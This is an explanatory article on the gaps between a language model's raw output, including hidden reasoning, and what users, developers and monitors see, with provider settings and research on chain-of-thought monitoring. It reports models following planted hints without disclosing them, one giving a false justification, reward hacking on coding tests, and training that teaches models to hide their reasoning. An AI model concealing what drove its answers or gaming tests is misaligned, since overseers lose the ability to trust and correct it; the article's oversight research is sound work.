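# Gaps between raw model outputs and what interfaces show to users and overseers

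## What a model generates and what reaches the screen

A language model is a program that produces text one small piece, or token, at a time. People seldom see its output directly, because products such as ChatGPT, Claude and the help window on a shop's website put software between the model and the screen. This software removes, condenses, cuts off or replaces some of the text. The *raw output* is every token the model generated for a request, before any software changed it. The *displayed output* is what a given observer receives after the software of the provider (the company that runs the model) and of the application has processed it. Each request has one raw output but several displayed outputs, because a customer, a programmer and a safety researcher at the provider see the same reply through different interfaces.

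The difference matters most to *overseers*, the people whose job is to check a model's behavior. They include the provider's safety staff, red-teamers (who attack a system on purpose to find its faults), outside evaluators, auditors and regulators. The difference also matters to anyone who sets up a *monitor*, a person or program that reads outputs to detect misbehavior. If they never see the passage that shows what the model did, they can clear a model that misbehaved or blame one that did not.

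### Tokens, channels and tool calls

A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes. It can be a character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that an English token is about four characters long. Models also have *special tokens* that mark structure, such as where a message begins or ends.

Much of what a current model writes is reasoning and tool calls rather than its answer. *Reasoning*, or chain of thought, is text that a model generates before or between parts of its answer to work through a task. A *tool call* is structured text that requests an action from software, such as searching, running code or editing a file. The model only writes the request, and other software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. Developers reach a hosted model through an API (application programming interface),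 which lets their program send requests and get structured replies. A chat application is one such program, with a window for the user.

The clearest public view of a raw output comes from gpt-oss, two models that OpenAI released in August 2025. They are *open-weight*, meaning that OpenAI published their parameters, so anyone can run them and read everything they generate. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes their message format, called harmony, in which every model message has a channel label for its "intended visibility". According to OpenAI's developer guide (2025), a message consists of a start marker, a header with the role and channel, a marker that closes the header, the content, and an end marker. The server stops generating when the model produces either of two special tokens, one marking the end of a complete answer and the other the end of a tool call.

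The model writes to three channels. Its reasoning goes to *analysis* and its answer to *final*. The *commentary* channel holds calls to the developer's own functions and occasionally a preamble, a short note telling the user what the model is about to do. Calls to the built-in browser and Python tools normally go to analysis with the reasoning, and the model's standard instructions for the Python tool state that the code "will not be shown to the user". The channels therefore sort text by audience, so a program the model wrote and ran can be hidden along with its reasoning.

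The blog post *What Is Reasoning* (2026) explains that the words between the reasoning markers are ordinary text, which the model puts there out of a habit learned in training, and nothing physical keeps them there. The post mentions older models that, with thinking switched off, reasoned inside a command-line tool by printing their thoughts to the null device, which discards whatever it receives. Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* describes a milder problem in Claude Opus 5, which, with thinking disabled, occasionally writes a tool call as plain text or leaves internal tags in its visible answer.

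### One reply, from generation to log

In a hypothetical case, a customer tells an online shop that the kettle from order 5512 has broken and asks for a refund. The shop has given its assistant instructions that the customer cannot see. Under these instructions, refunds end after 30 days. The assistant may make an exception for items under $50, but may offer it only to customers who ask for a manager. The model generates five pieces of text, each wrapped in the markers described above.

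| Piece | Destination | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | analysis | Customer wants a refund on order 5512. Need the delivery date. Use lookup_order. |
| 2 | commentary, for the user | Let me look up your order. |
| 3 | commentary, addressed to the function lookup_order | {"order_id": "5512"} |
| 4 | analysis | Delivered 41 days ago, limit is 30 days. Instructions allow an exception under $50 but say not to offer it unless the customer asks for a manager. Kettle cost $38, so it would qualify. No manager mentioned. Decline. |
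| 5 | final | I'm sorry the kettle broke. Our refund window is 30 days and your order arrived 41 days ago, so I can't refund it. |

The model runs twice. In the first run, it writes pieces 1 to 3 and ends with the special token for a tool call, and the server stops it there. The shop's program then looks up the order and adds the delivery date and price to the model's input. In the second run, the model writes pieces 4 and 5. Piece 1 stays in the input for this run because gpt-oss models need their earlier reasoning to continue properly after a tool call.

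A *parser* then sorts the stream of tokens by its markers. NVIDIA's Dynamo, a program for serving models, includes several parsers. *Reasoning Parsing (Dynamo)* gives an example in which a model works out when one train will catch another. The parser puts the arithmetic in a field named "reasoning_content" and the one-sentence answer in a field named "content". A second parser handles tool calls afterwards.

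Parsers follow simple rules that differ between model families. Many models wrap their reasoning in a pair of tags, while the Granite models introduce it with the plain English phrase "Here's my thought process:". Some parsers treat everything from the first token as reasoning until a closing tag appears. For gpt-oss, the *gptoss reasoning parser* in vLLM, another serving program, searches backward for the final-channel marker and then checks that the message content opens within 20 tokens of it. Configuring the wrong parser can put reasoning in the answer, or the answer in the reasoning.

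The provider's summarizer and filters come next. A *reasoning summary* is a shorter text, usually written by a second model, that replaces the reasoning. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) says that the company's own products use a summarizer model that also reviews the reasoning and blocks harmful content. Anthropic also uses a different model for summaries, and the model that did the thinking never receives them, so it cannot correct their mistakes. For the kettle, a summary might read: "I compared the delivery date with the 30-day refund window and found that the order falls outside it." That summary is accurate but omits the exception.

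The API response puts the surviving parts in labeled fields: the tool call, the messages for the user, a token count and, depending on the provider's current settings, a summary. It may also contain an *encrypted reasoning block*, which holds the reasoning in a form only the provider can read. The developer stores the block and sends it back with the next request, and Anthropic's server decrypts it to reconstruct the original text.

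Kundel (2025), in *Verifying gpt-oss implementations*, asks providers that serve gpt-oss to return the model's raw reasoning to developers, who have to pass it back after each tool call, but adds that end users should not see it. OpenAI extended its API format so that a single reasoning item can hold both a summary for display and the raw text for the developer.

The application then determines what the user sees. For example, the chat library kani has a "show_reasoning" setting for gpt-oss and checks whether each piece of text is visible to the user before passing it on. The shop's chat page prints only pieces 2 and 5.

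The last stage is the stored log, which can lack the model's reasoning even though people tend to treat it as the full record. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, saves every session to disk. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, a blogger describes opening these files expecting to find the model's reasoning and finding a 600-character signature with no text. This is one person's report, but it matches Anthropic's description of the default on its recent models, which is an empty text field beside an encrypted signature. Conversation histories can also omit reasoning. OpenAI tells developers to drop gpt-oss's earlier reasoning once a final answer has arrived, so a history saved in the form required for the next request would contain the kettle answer without pieces 1 and 4.

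### What each observer receives

Suppose the shop rents a closed model whose provider returns only summaries. The shop also hires an outside red-teamer, who works from the chat page and the application's log. The log keeps messages and tool calls but not summaries.

| Part of the reply | Customer | Shop's developer | Outside red-teamer | Provider's monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markers and headers | no | no | no | yes |
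| Reasoning (pieces 1 and 4) | no | summary and encrypted block | no | full text |
| Preamble (piece 2) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Tool call (piece 3) and its result | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Answer (piece 5) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Token counts | no | yes | no | yes |

The last column shows what a monitor at the provider *can* receive; the provider chooses whether a monitor reads any given request. With gpt-oss, the developer's column would also contain the full reasoning.

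The four observers could reach different conclusions. The customer now wrongly believes that a refund is impossible. The developer has an accurate summary that gives no hint of a problem. The red-teamer can see from the tool result that the kettle cost $38, but this means little to someone who doesn't know the rule about exceptions. Only piece 4 shows that the model recognized that the kettle qualified and then withheld the offer because the shop had told it to. That changes how the answer should be judged and shifts much of the blame from the model to the shop's instructions. Piece 4 also shows why a business might want the reasoning hidden. OpenAI lists the exposure of developers' instructions among its reasons for keeping raw reasoning from end users.

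The customer reads 29 of the 80 words the model wrote, not counting the tool call. In real replies, the share that users see is often much smaller. OpenAI reports that the smaller gpt-oss model used an average of more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning per problem on AIME, a mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number below 1,000.

### Four operations

Everything that happens to the text on its way to the screen falls into four categories, and the kettle reply can illustrate each.

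*Stripping* removes parts of the output by type without replacing them. The parser strips the markers around all five pieces, along with the header that addresses piece 3 to lookup_order. Stripped tokens still count toward the bill. OpenAI explains in its guide to token counting that GPT-5 models generate formatting tokens that never appear in the message content, so the reported output token count can exceed that of the visible text even when there are no reasoning tokens. Formatting adds tokens to the input too. In the forum thread *Discrepancy in Token Counts Between tiktoken and API Usage for o4-mini/gpt-4o-mini*, a developer accounted for 30 billed input tokens as two messages of nine and ten tokens, four structural tokens around each message, and three more to open the reply.

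*Summarizing* replaces a passage with a shorter one. Pieces 1 and 4 become the single sentence about the 30-day window. A reader can see that a summary exists but cannot tell from it what the summarizer left out.

*Truncating* cuts off the end of the text. If the shop had set a low limit on output tokens, generation could have stopped halfway through piece 4, and the customer would have received the preamble and no answer. OpenAI warns in its guide to reasoning models that a reply can hit its limit before any visible text appears, and the developer still pays for the reasoning. In both cases even the raw output is incomplete, because the model never generated the ending. A log viewer that shows only the first lines of a long tool call also truncates, but the rest still exists somewhere.

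*Filtering* blocks, redacts or replaces text because of what it contains. If piece 5 had included another customer's phone number, an output filter might have blanked the number or stopped the whole reply. The software sometimes reports this. According to OpenAI's API documentation, an interrupted response can have the status "incomplete" with the content filter as the reason.

The operations can overlap so that an observer cannot tell which one changed the output. OpenAI's summarizer both condenses and blocks content, so a topic may be missing from a summary because it was cut for brevity or because a safety rule blocked it.

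### Reasoning text and the computation behind it

Even an overseer who obtains the whole raw output may not learn why the model declined the refund. Piece 4 gives the reason that the customer had not asked for a manager, but piece 4 is also text that the model generated. The answer came from a very large numerical computation, and something the text never mentions, perhaps the customer's angry tone, may have influenced it. *Faithfulness* is how far the reasoning text reflects what determined the model's answer. *Summary fidelity* is how far a reasoning summary reflects the reasoning it replaces.

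People often confuse whether displayed text matches the raw output with whether the model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its decision. Either can fail without the other. A summarizer could condense piece 4 accurately, including the exception, and still mislead its reader if the tone of the complaint actually decided the matter. Or piece 4 could describe the decision exactly, but a user shown only the bland sentence about the refund window wouldn't learn the reason. Access to raw output recovers only what was lost between the raw and displayed text. How much an overseer gains from it therefore depends on how faithful the reasoning was, which researchers have to measure separately.

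Training can make a model's reasoning less faithful. OpenAI reports that when training directly penalized "bad thoughts" in the reasoning, models could learn to hide their thinking and misbehave anyway. For that reason, the company did not directly optimize the reasoning of its gpt-oss models. As a result, their reasoning can contain invented content and language that breaks OpenAI's safety policies, and OpenAI tells developers to filter, moderate or summarize it before showing it to users. Keeping the reasoning useful for monitoring in this way therefore gives developers a reason not to show users the raw text.

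## Finding out how much reasoning a product shows

A panel labeled "thinking" may hold the model's own reasoning, another model's summary of it, or a few status lines, and the wording doesn't reliably show which. Anthropic's guide to its thinking feature includes an example request for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The thinking returned is a few terse lines of arithmetic that look like scratch work, but according to the guide, this field never holds the raw reasoning. OpenAI's sample summary, for a question about the capital of France, uses the first person and is 74 words long, followed by a six-word answer.

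Speed is also a poor clue to whether displayed reasoning is a summary, because Anthropic streams its summaries as the summarizer produces them, with little added delay. In the forum thread *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*, one participant doubted that Claude's displayed reasoning could be a summary, because it appears in real time. Other participants drew opposite conclusions from Anthropic's published documents. The question is easier to settle by checking the documentation, the response fields, the default settings and the token count.

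### Four checks

The documentation has to be current and specific to the exact model and product. The model matters because even models from the same company can differ. According to Anthropic's guide of August 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models returned a summary in the same response format. A program written for Sonnet 3.7 would therefore have run unchanged on a Claude 4 model, but with summaries in the field that used to hold raw text. The product matters because a chat application may show less than the API behind it.

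Next, the observer should save a complete API response, because applications and log viewers omit parts of it. In *OpenAI GPT5 Responses API Logs Show &lt;no output&gt; Despite Having an Output*, a developer found that OpenAI's log page listed GPT-5 responses as having no output, although each contained an answer. Another forum user attributed this to the page reading only the first item of each response, which for GPT-5 was an empty reasoning summary.

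The saved response stores reasoning in a labeled place. Anthropic returns a block of type "thinking", with a text field and an encrypted signature. OpenAI returns an item of type "reasoning" with a list of summaries. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a "thought" step with a signature and an optional summary. On Claude, the response has no thinking block if the model skipped reasoning on an easy request, but a block with an empty text field means that the model reasoned and the API withheld the text. Checking for a block this way doesn't work on Gemini, because Google includes the signature even when the model barely reasoned.

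One default determines whether the model reasons and another determines whether the API returns any of the reasoning, so each needs its own check. Claude Opus 4.8 thinks only if the request turns thinking on. Claude Opus 5.5 always thinks, and developers cannot turn it off, but it returns no thinking text unless they ask for it. The simplest test is to send the same request twice, once with no reasoning settings and once asking explicitly for a summary, and compare the responses. The observer should confirm that thinking was active in both, since Anthropic's API silently disables it for a request if the developer switches modes partway through a series of tool calls.

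The last check compares the reasoning tokens the provider counted with the text it returned. OpenAI reports reasoning tokens under "output_tokens_details", and Google reports them as "total_thought_tokens". Anthropic bills thinking as part of the output, so for Claude the observer has to take the output total and subtract an estimate for the answer and any tool calls. Google's guide includes a sample response to a logic puzzle about three houses that used 297 thought tokens, or roughly 1,200 characters of reasoning at about four characters per token. A 300-character summary could contain at most about a quarter of that text.

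Comparing the reasoning token count with the length of the displayed text is imprecise for short passages, where formatting tokens and the estimate of four characters per token can skew the result. But when a model uses 20,000 reasoning tokens and the summary is a paragraph long, the product is clearly leaving out most of the reasoning text. The count also distinguishes a panel that is empty because the model used no reasoning tokens from one that is empty because the product hides thousands of them. A close match between the count and the text is weaker evidence that the product shows the raw reasoning, because a second model can rewrite a passage without shortening it.

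### What the providers return now

The table gives the API settings as of late 2026. For comparison, the last row shows an open-weight model on a server that follows OpenAI's request to return the raw reasoning to developers.

| Provider | Raw reasoning | Summary | Default | Who writes the summary | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | no | yes, on supported models | unreadable reasoning item, no summary | a summarizer model | the newest models may require organization verification |
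| Anthropic | no | yes | empty text field on newer models, summary on older ones | a different model from the one that did the thinking | the "updates" setting is in beta |
| Google | no | yes | final output only | not named in Google's guides | none for the free or paid tier; some steps have no summary |
| gpt-oss on a compliant server | yes, for developers | only if someone adds a summarizer | full text to the developer | whichever model the developer chooses | none, since anyone can run the model |

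Anthropic's "display" setting controls the text and has three values. With "summarized", thinking blocks contain a readable summary. With "omitted", their text field is empty. With "updates", the reasoning is also omitted, but the response includes the short progress notes that some models write for users between tool calls. These notes also arrive in thinking blocks, so under "updates" any text in a thinking block is a progress note, not reasoning. Under "summarized", nothing in the response distinguishes a progress note from a summary of reasoning. Anthropic states that no display setting returns the raw chain of thought.

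Of the 19 Claude models in Anthropic's current configuration table, 14 default to "omitted". They are Opus 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5, Sonnet 5 and 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Mythos Preview, and versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models default to "summarized". Anthropic recommends omission for applications that do not show thinking to users, because the answer starts to appear sooner when the server does not stream the thinking first. Under either setting, the developer pays for every thinking token the model generated.

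Asking the model to write out its reasoning in the answer is an unreliable way around these settings. Six recent models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, may refuse such a request with the category "reasoning_extraction". A red-teamer should record that category, because otherwise the refusal could be mistaken for an objection to the question's subject. If the model complies, it writes a new explanation, which may not repeat the reasoning in the hidden block.

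OpenAI calls its reasoning items opaque. An item records that the model reasoned and can carry the reasoning forward to later requests, but the API does not return the reasoning text. Developers who want a summary have to request one with the value "auto", "concise" or "detailed", and "auto" selects the most detailed summarizer the model supports. Some organizations must verify themselves with OpenAI before they can get summaries. A verified developer and an unverified one can receive different amounts of text from the same model, so an auditor should check whether verification explains the difference before comparing their records.

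Developers using Gemini turn summaries on by setting "thinking_summaries" to "auto", or by setting "includeThoughts" to true in Google's older API. A step can arrive with a signature but no summary, and Google lists three causes: the request was so simple that the model did too little reasoning to summarize, the developer disabled summaries, or the thought was of a type, such as an image, that may have no text summary. The thought token count helps check the first cause, since a few dozen tokens would be consistent with it and several thousand would not.

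Someone who runs gpt-oss on their own machine can check the returned fields against the tokens the model generated. This is not possible on a rented server, but a person with enough hardware could run the same published model and compare its typical reasoning lengths with the host's, although two runs will seldom match word for word.

### Encrypted reasoning blocks

All three closed providers return encrypted reasoning blocks, because a model retains nothing between requests and needs its earlier reasoning again after a tool call. OpenAI and Google both offer to store the conversation on their own servers, but some developers prefer to manage the history themselves, and some organizations have a Zero Data Retention agreement with OpenAI. In those cases, an encrypted block lets the developer store the reasoning on the provider's behalf.

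In the kettle shop example, the model notes in the first run that it needs the delivery date, and the block would carry that note to the second run. OpenAI calls the encrypted field "encrypted_content", Anthropic calls it a signature, and Google calls it a thought signature.

The shop cannot read the block, because only the provider can decrypt it. Nor can the shop rewrite the reasoning. Anthropic uses the signature to verify that Claude generated the block, and the server ignores any text a developer types into the empty field of an omitted block. So an organization can store all of its model's reasoning and still be unable to audit any of it without the provider's help.

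Providers also restrict where a block will work, which can spoil an audit that replays old conversations. OpenAI drops reasoning items when a developer moves the conversation to another model family, a less capable model or another organization. It describes this as a safeguard against distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. Beginning with GPT-6.2, OpenAI also drops a reasoning item if someone has edited the conversation before it or changed the identifier of the end user. Anthropic's seven newest models run a similar check, and a request can fail with an error if its earlier messages have changed. Blocks from four of those models work only in the account that produced them or in a linked one.

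An auditor might want to know, for example, whether the customer's angry tone influenced the refund decision. The auditor could test this by softening the customer's opening message in the stored conversation and replaying the rest. On GPT-6.2, that edit makes the API discard the reasoning that follows it. The replay therefore differs from the original in both the customer's tone and the missing reasoning, and either could change the answer. If the auditor works from a different organization's account, the API discards the reasoning even without an edit. OpenAI's responses can list the removed items and the reason for each under "input_transformations", so the auditor can detect the problem. Regenerating the whole conversation from the edited message avoids it.

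### How the settings changed

When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it hid the raw reasoning and showed users only a summary. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 with its raw thinking visible. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the only exceptions were extreme cases of harmful content.

Anthropic introduced reasoning summaries with Claude 4 in May 2025. Axios' *Anthropic unveils the latest Claudes with claim to AI coding crown* (2025) quoted the company as wanting "to preserve visibility for users while better securing our models." Google stopped showing Gemini 2.5 Pro's raw reasoning the same year. A participant in the thread about Opus 4.6 remembered that reasoning as unusually well structured, but can no longer measure it. Any research that depends on a provider's raw text has the same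 weakness, because the provider can end access before anyone repeats the study.

In 2026, newer Claude models began omitting reasoning summaries by default. Claude Opus 4.6 still returns summaries unless the developer chooses otherwise. Opus 4.7, which longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* dates to April 16, 2026, returns an empty field by default. So does Claude Sonnet 5, described in Anthropic's *System Card* of June 30, 2026. A developer who upgraded from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 without changing the display setting would have stopped receiving summaries, but the responses would still have contained thinking blocks in the same format.

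A statement from the Claude 4 launch still causes confusion about how much of its reasoning Claude shows. The May 2025 system card reported that around 5% of thought processes were long enough to trigger summarization and that the vast majority were "shown in full." Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* gave the same figure. Both documents applied the figure to the two models in general without naming a product, so it is unclear whether it covered the chat application, the API or both.

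The evidence is mixed on whether the 5% figure applied to developers using the API. That same May, Willison's *Updated Anthropic model comparison table* pointed to a note on the new summarized thinking in Anthropic's migration guide. By August, the API guide stated without qualification that Claude 4 models return a summary, and warned that the billed token count would not match the visible one. This suggests that the 5% figure described the chat application. But the system card offered developers a special mode for receiving unsummarized thought processes, which implies that the figure applied to them too. The August guide also noted that the first few lines of thinking were more verbose than the rest.

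Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5, published in October, could reconcile the two accounts. It describes a second copy of Haiku that summarizes a very long thought process only "beyond a certain point." If the API worked the same way, developers would have received short thought processes in full, because these would have ended before the summarizer started. This reading is plausible, but the API guide never states that short thoughts are left unsummarized. The figure no longer applies to the API in any case, because Anthropic now describes all thinking text there as a summary, and summaries for Claude Mythos Preview begin at the first token.

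Even in 2025, the 5% figure was a poor guide to how much text was missing, because it counted thought processes and the longest ones were summarized. If 95 out of 100 thought processes average 500 tokens and the other five average 10,000, the five long ones contain 50,000 of the 97,500 tokens, a little over half of the reasoning. They would also tend to come from the hardest tasks, such as long programming jobs, where an overseer has the most to look for.

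### When a requested summary does not arrive

Developers can request a reasoning summary with the correct settings and still not get one. In the OpenAI forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, developers who had requested summaries reported getting empty ones. One cited an o3 response from August 2025 with 12 empty summaries. Another said GPT-5 returned no summaries by default, and returned them about half the time after they changed the summary setting to "auto".

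Most of the gaps occurred around tool calls. One developer in the thread saw summaries before most text replies but usually none directly before a tool call, and suspected that the reasoning there was too short to summarize. OpenAI did not give that explanation in its reply. It said the omissions on o3 and o3-pro were known and expected under certain conditions, particularly when a request includes tools, and announced an improved summary system for GPT-5 models that would later reach the older ones. A developer who reported the same problem with GPT-5.2 was told that occasional empty summaries were still expected.

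OpenAI suggested leaving tools out of the request as a workaround. This may help developers who don't need tools, but it doesn't work for testing an agent, because a model without tools can't take the actions the tester wants explained. The missing summaries would also have come just before the model searched, ran code or changed a file.

Other gaps came from faults or from changes to a single product. In *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, JD42 reported in 2026 that OpenAI's "concise" setting had stopped returning text, while "auto" and "detailed" still worked. The person who answered reproduced the problem on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini and passed it on to OpenAI. In *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries*, a user reported that summaries disappeared from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, on July 9, 2026, leaving an empty placeholder, although the API still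 delivered them. In *Missing Gemini thought summaries*, a user reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had suddenly stopped returning summaries for ordinary requests, though it still returned them for streamed ones.

These reports come from individual developers, and nobody has published a count of how often summaries go missing across all requests. Still, they show which comparisons are worth making. If a summary is empty but the reasoning token count is high, the observer can try another summary setting, then switch between streamed and ordinary requests, then send the same task through the API instead of the finished product. If the summary returns after one of these changes, the cause is probably the software. OpenAI's staff ask for the request's ID and time when they investigate such cases.

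Empty summaries can also distort a monitoring result. Suppose an overseer reads the summaries from 200 tool calls, finds 100 empty, and flags 10 of the others as suspicious. The flagged rate is 5% if the empty summaries count as clean and 10% if they are left out. The 10% figure is sound only if summaries go missing independently of what the model was doing, and the reports about tool calls suggest that they don't. It is safer to report both the flagged and the empty summaries, and to check the tool log for the actions behind the empty ones.

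## What is missed when only the final answer is visible

When a reasoning summary is empty, or a red-teamer works only from a chat page, the overseer has to judge the model by its answer and perhaps its tool calls. Researchers have used two kinds of experiments to measure what the overseer misses. Some plant a hint in a question and check whether the answer mentions that the hint mattered. Others give a monitor records of a model's work, with and without the reasoning, and compare how well it spots misbehavior. Both have found that the reasoning reveals a good deal that the answer omits. That advantage may not last, because the newest models can do more without writing out their reasoning.

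### The planted-hint experiment

The researcher asks the model a multiple-choice question and records its choice. The researcher then repeats the question with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a sentence stating that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model chose A the first time and C the second, the hint probably changed its answer. Finally, the researcher reads the second reply for any sign that the professor's opinion influenced the answer.

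Comparing the model's choices with and without the hint shows the hint's influence independently of anything the model wrote about itself, so the researcher can check the model's text against the result. The hint points to a wrong option because a model that picks the right one may have known the answer already.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models. The 498 questions came from MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and six times with a hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. Young used the setting that makes a model's output as repeatable as possible, so that fewer answers would change by chance.

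Five of the six hints consisted of added text. One was the professor's opinion, and another was a statement that the model had chosen the wrong option in an earlier conversation. A third put the option in tags that looked like the dataset's answer key, a fourth described it as the answer the automated grader expected, and the fifth attributed it to unauthorized access to the answer key. The sixth hint moved the wrong option to the top of the list without adding any text.

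### What the answers left out

In a March 2026 follow-up, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words connected with each hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized". The search covered 10,506 influenced answers, meaning those that matched the wrong option in the hint.

| Where hint-related words appear | Answers | Share | Per 1,000 influenced answers |
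|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% | 324 |
| Reasoning only | 5,820 | 55.4% | 554 |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% | 5 |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% | 118 |

The last column adds up to 1,001 because of rounding. Out of 1,000 influenced answers, someone who reads only the answers will find the hint mentioned in about 330, while someone who also reads the reasoning will find it in about 880. The reasoning mentions the hint in 554 of the about 670 cases where the answer doesn't, a little over four-fifths.

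These percentages describe influenced answers only. The models took the hinted option in about 29% of the 35,856 runs with a hint, so they mentioned the hint in their reasoning but not in their answer in roughly one hinted run in six. *Lie to Me* counts slightly fewer influenced answers (10,276), mostly because it leaves out the 186 that followed the reordered options. For the five text hints, the two papers' counts differ by only 44, so the papers evidently describe almost the same answers.

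An overseer with full access to the text would miss the hint's influence on the 118 answers in the last row. A tester can still detect it by comparing the choices made with and without the hint, which doesn't require reading the model's reasoning. But the tester has to know what to vary, such as the customer's tone in the kettle case. An auditor who doesn't already suspect a particular influence needs a clue in the text.

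The 55.4% figure is an average over models with very different rates. The rate was 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B and 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash, and five of the 12 models were above 80%. The two models with the lowest rates, Qwen3.5-27B and DeepSeek-R1, produced almost a quarter of the influenced answers. Counting every model equally would give an average of 58.4%, but neither average is a good guess for an untested model.

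Disclosure also varied with the type of hint. It was most common for the professor hint, which 58.8% of the influenced replies acknowledged in both the reasoning and the final answer. It was much less common for the model's own supposed earlier choice, which 72.2% of the influenced replies mentioned only in the reasoning. For the hint about unauthorized access, that share was 62.7%.

Some answers included a false explanation instead of none. On a question about diabetic patients, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning included the point that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which supported option B. The hint pointed to option D, and the model's answer justified D on the grounds that diluted urine leaves fewer mineral deposits on a catheter. According to Young, that argument does not appear in the reasoning. A reader who saw only the answer would have seen a plausible medical argument for the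 wrong option.

### Short answers and keyword searches

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B shows one of the widest gaps between reasoning and answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young found hint-related words in 93.0% of its reasoning and 0.0% of its answers. The gap is probably less sinister than it looks, because the prompt required the model to select exactly one answer, and many of its answers are a single letter, which leaves no room to acknowledge a hint.

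One question was what share of Americans consider it very important for the media to be free from government censorship. GPT-OSS-120B noted in its reasoning that the user had cited unauthorized access to the answer key, then settled on B. Its final answer was just "B". A monitor that sees only the answer misses the user's influence on it, whether the model was being terse or evasive. But the 0.0% figure does not show what GPT-OSS-120B would have written if the prompt had asked it to justify its choice.

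The keyword search is also crude, and Young calls the rates it produces approximate. A search for "professor" misses a phrase like "the person who asked seems knowledgeable". The lists also include common words like "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can turn up in reasoning that has nothing to do with the hint. A passage of several thousand tokens is far more likely to contain one of these words than a one-letter answer.

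Young also had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint, which is a stricter test than whether it mentioned the hint. On this test, the acknowledgment rate fell from 93.0% to 84.9% for GPT-OSS-120B and from 99.3% to 68.3% for Qwen3.5-27B. The rate across all 12 models was 69.7%, so a reader of the reasoning could see the hint's influence in about 700 of 1,000 influenced answers. That is still around twice the number in which the keyword search found the hint mentioned in the answer, though the two methods are not strictly comparable.

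Length limits add some further uncertainty. About 6.5% of the influenced replies reached a cap on output tokens, which may have cut off an acknowledgment in the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* estimates that this changed the overall result by at most three percentage points. However, it also reports that the hint appeared only in the reasoning in 65.6% of the capped replies and 47.4% of the others, which combine to about 49%, not the overall 55.4%. It is therefore safer to read the result as "roughly half" than as a precise figure.

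### Monitors with and without the reasoning

*Uplift* is a practical measure of what an overseer gains from reading a model's reasoning. It is the monitor's accuracy with the reasoning minus its accuracy without it. Suppose a monitor reviews 200 programming sessions, and the model cheated in half of them. If the monitor judges 150 correctly from the actions alone and 180 when it also reads the reasoning, its accuracy rises from 75% to 90%, an uplift of 15 percentage points. The test must include innocent sessions, because otherwise a monitor could score 100% by flagging everything, as it could have in Young's sample, where every answer was influenced.

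In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues compared monitoring a model's reasoning with monitoring only its actions and outputs, to detect cheating in programming tasks. They studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work, for example by making the tests pass without fixing the program. A second language model monitored OpenAI's o3-mini. Monitoring the reasoning was far more effective, and it worked even with GPT-4o, a weaker model than o3-mini, as the monitor.

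The monitor that couldn't see the model's reasoning in this experiment still had more information than a reader of Young's one-letter answers, because it could see what the model did to the code. Seeing the reasoning helped anyway, and one likely explanation is that the same edit can be honest or dishonest. A programmer might skip a test because it is out of date or because the program fails it, and the edited file looks identical in both cases. A written plan to get past the test would show that the edit was dishonest.

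OpenAI later repeated the comparison over a wider range of tasks. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring the reasoning beat monitoring only actions and final outputs in almost every setting, and that longer reasoning tended to reveal more. The full paper, *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), adds that when the first record is unclear, the overseer can ask the model follow-up questions and give the monitor the reasoning behind the model's replies. This improved detection.

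The uplift from seeing a model's reasoning also depends on how much its actions reveal. If a model deletes a company's database, the tool call shows the damage, and the reasoning can only help explain it. The uplift is largest when the visible behavior has an innocent explanation, as when deliberately poor work looks like an honest mistake. A summary of the reasoning falls somewhere between seeing only the actions and seeing the full reasoning, since it helps only if it keeps the sentence that reveals the misbehavior.

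These results come from models that are no longer current. OpenAI released o3-mini in early 2025, and the later tests included GPT-5 Thinking, released that summer. Young's 12 models are somewhat newer, from 2025 and early 2026, but none is a closed model from a leading laboratory.

### How much the reasoning leaves out

An overseer who reads the reasoning may still miss what decided the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested this with the planted-hint design. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so length is not evidence of fuller disclosure.

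Young got a much higher figure, 74.8%, for the same DeepSeek model. *Lie to Me* suggests three reasons: its hints were more explicit, its judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgments, and the company hosting the model may have updated it. The choice of judge can change the rate substantially. On the same set of influenced answers, Claude Sonnet 4 found an acknowledgment in 69.7%, while a procedure combining keyword rules with a panel of three other models found one in 82.6%. A faithfulness rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which hints and judge were used, and comparisons between models are safest within a single study.

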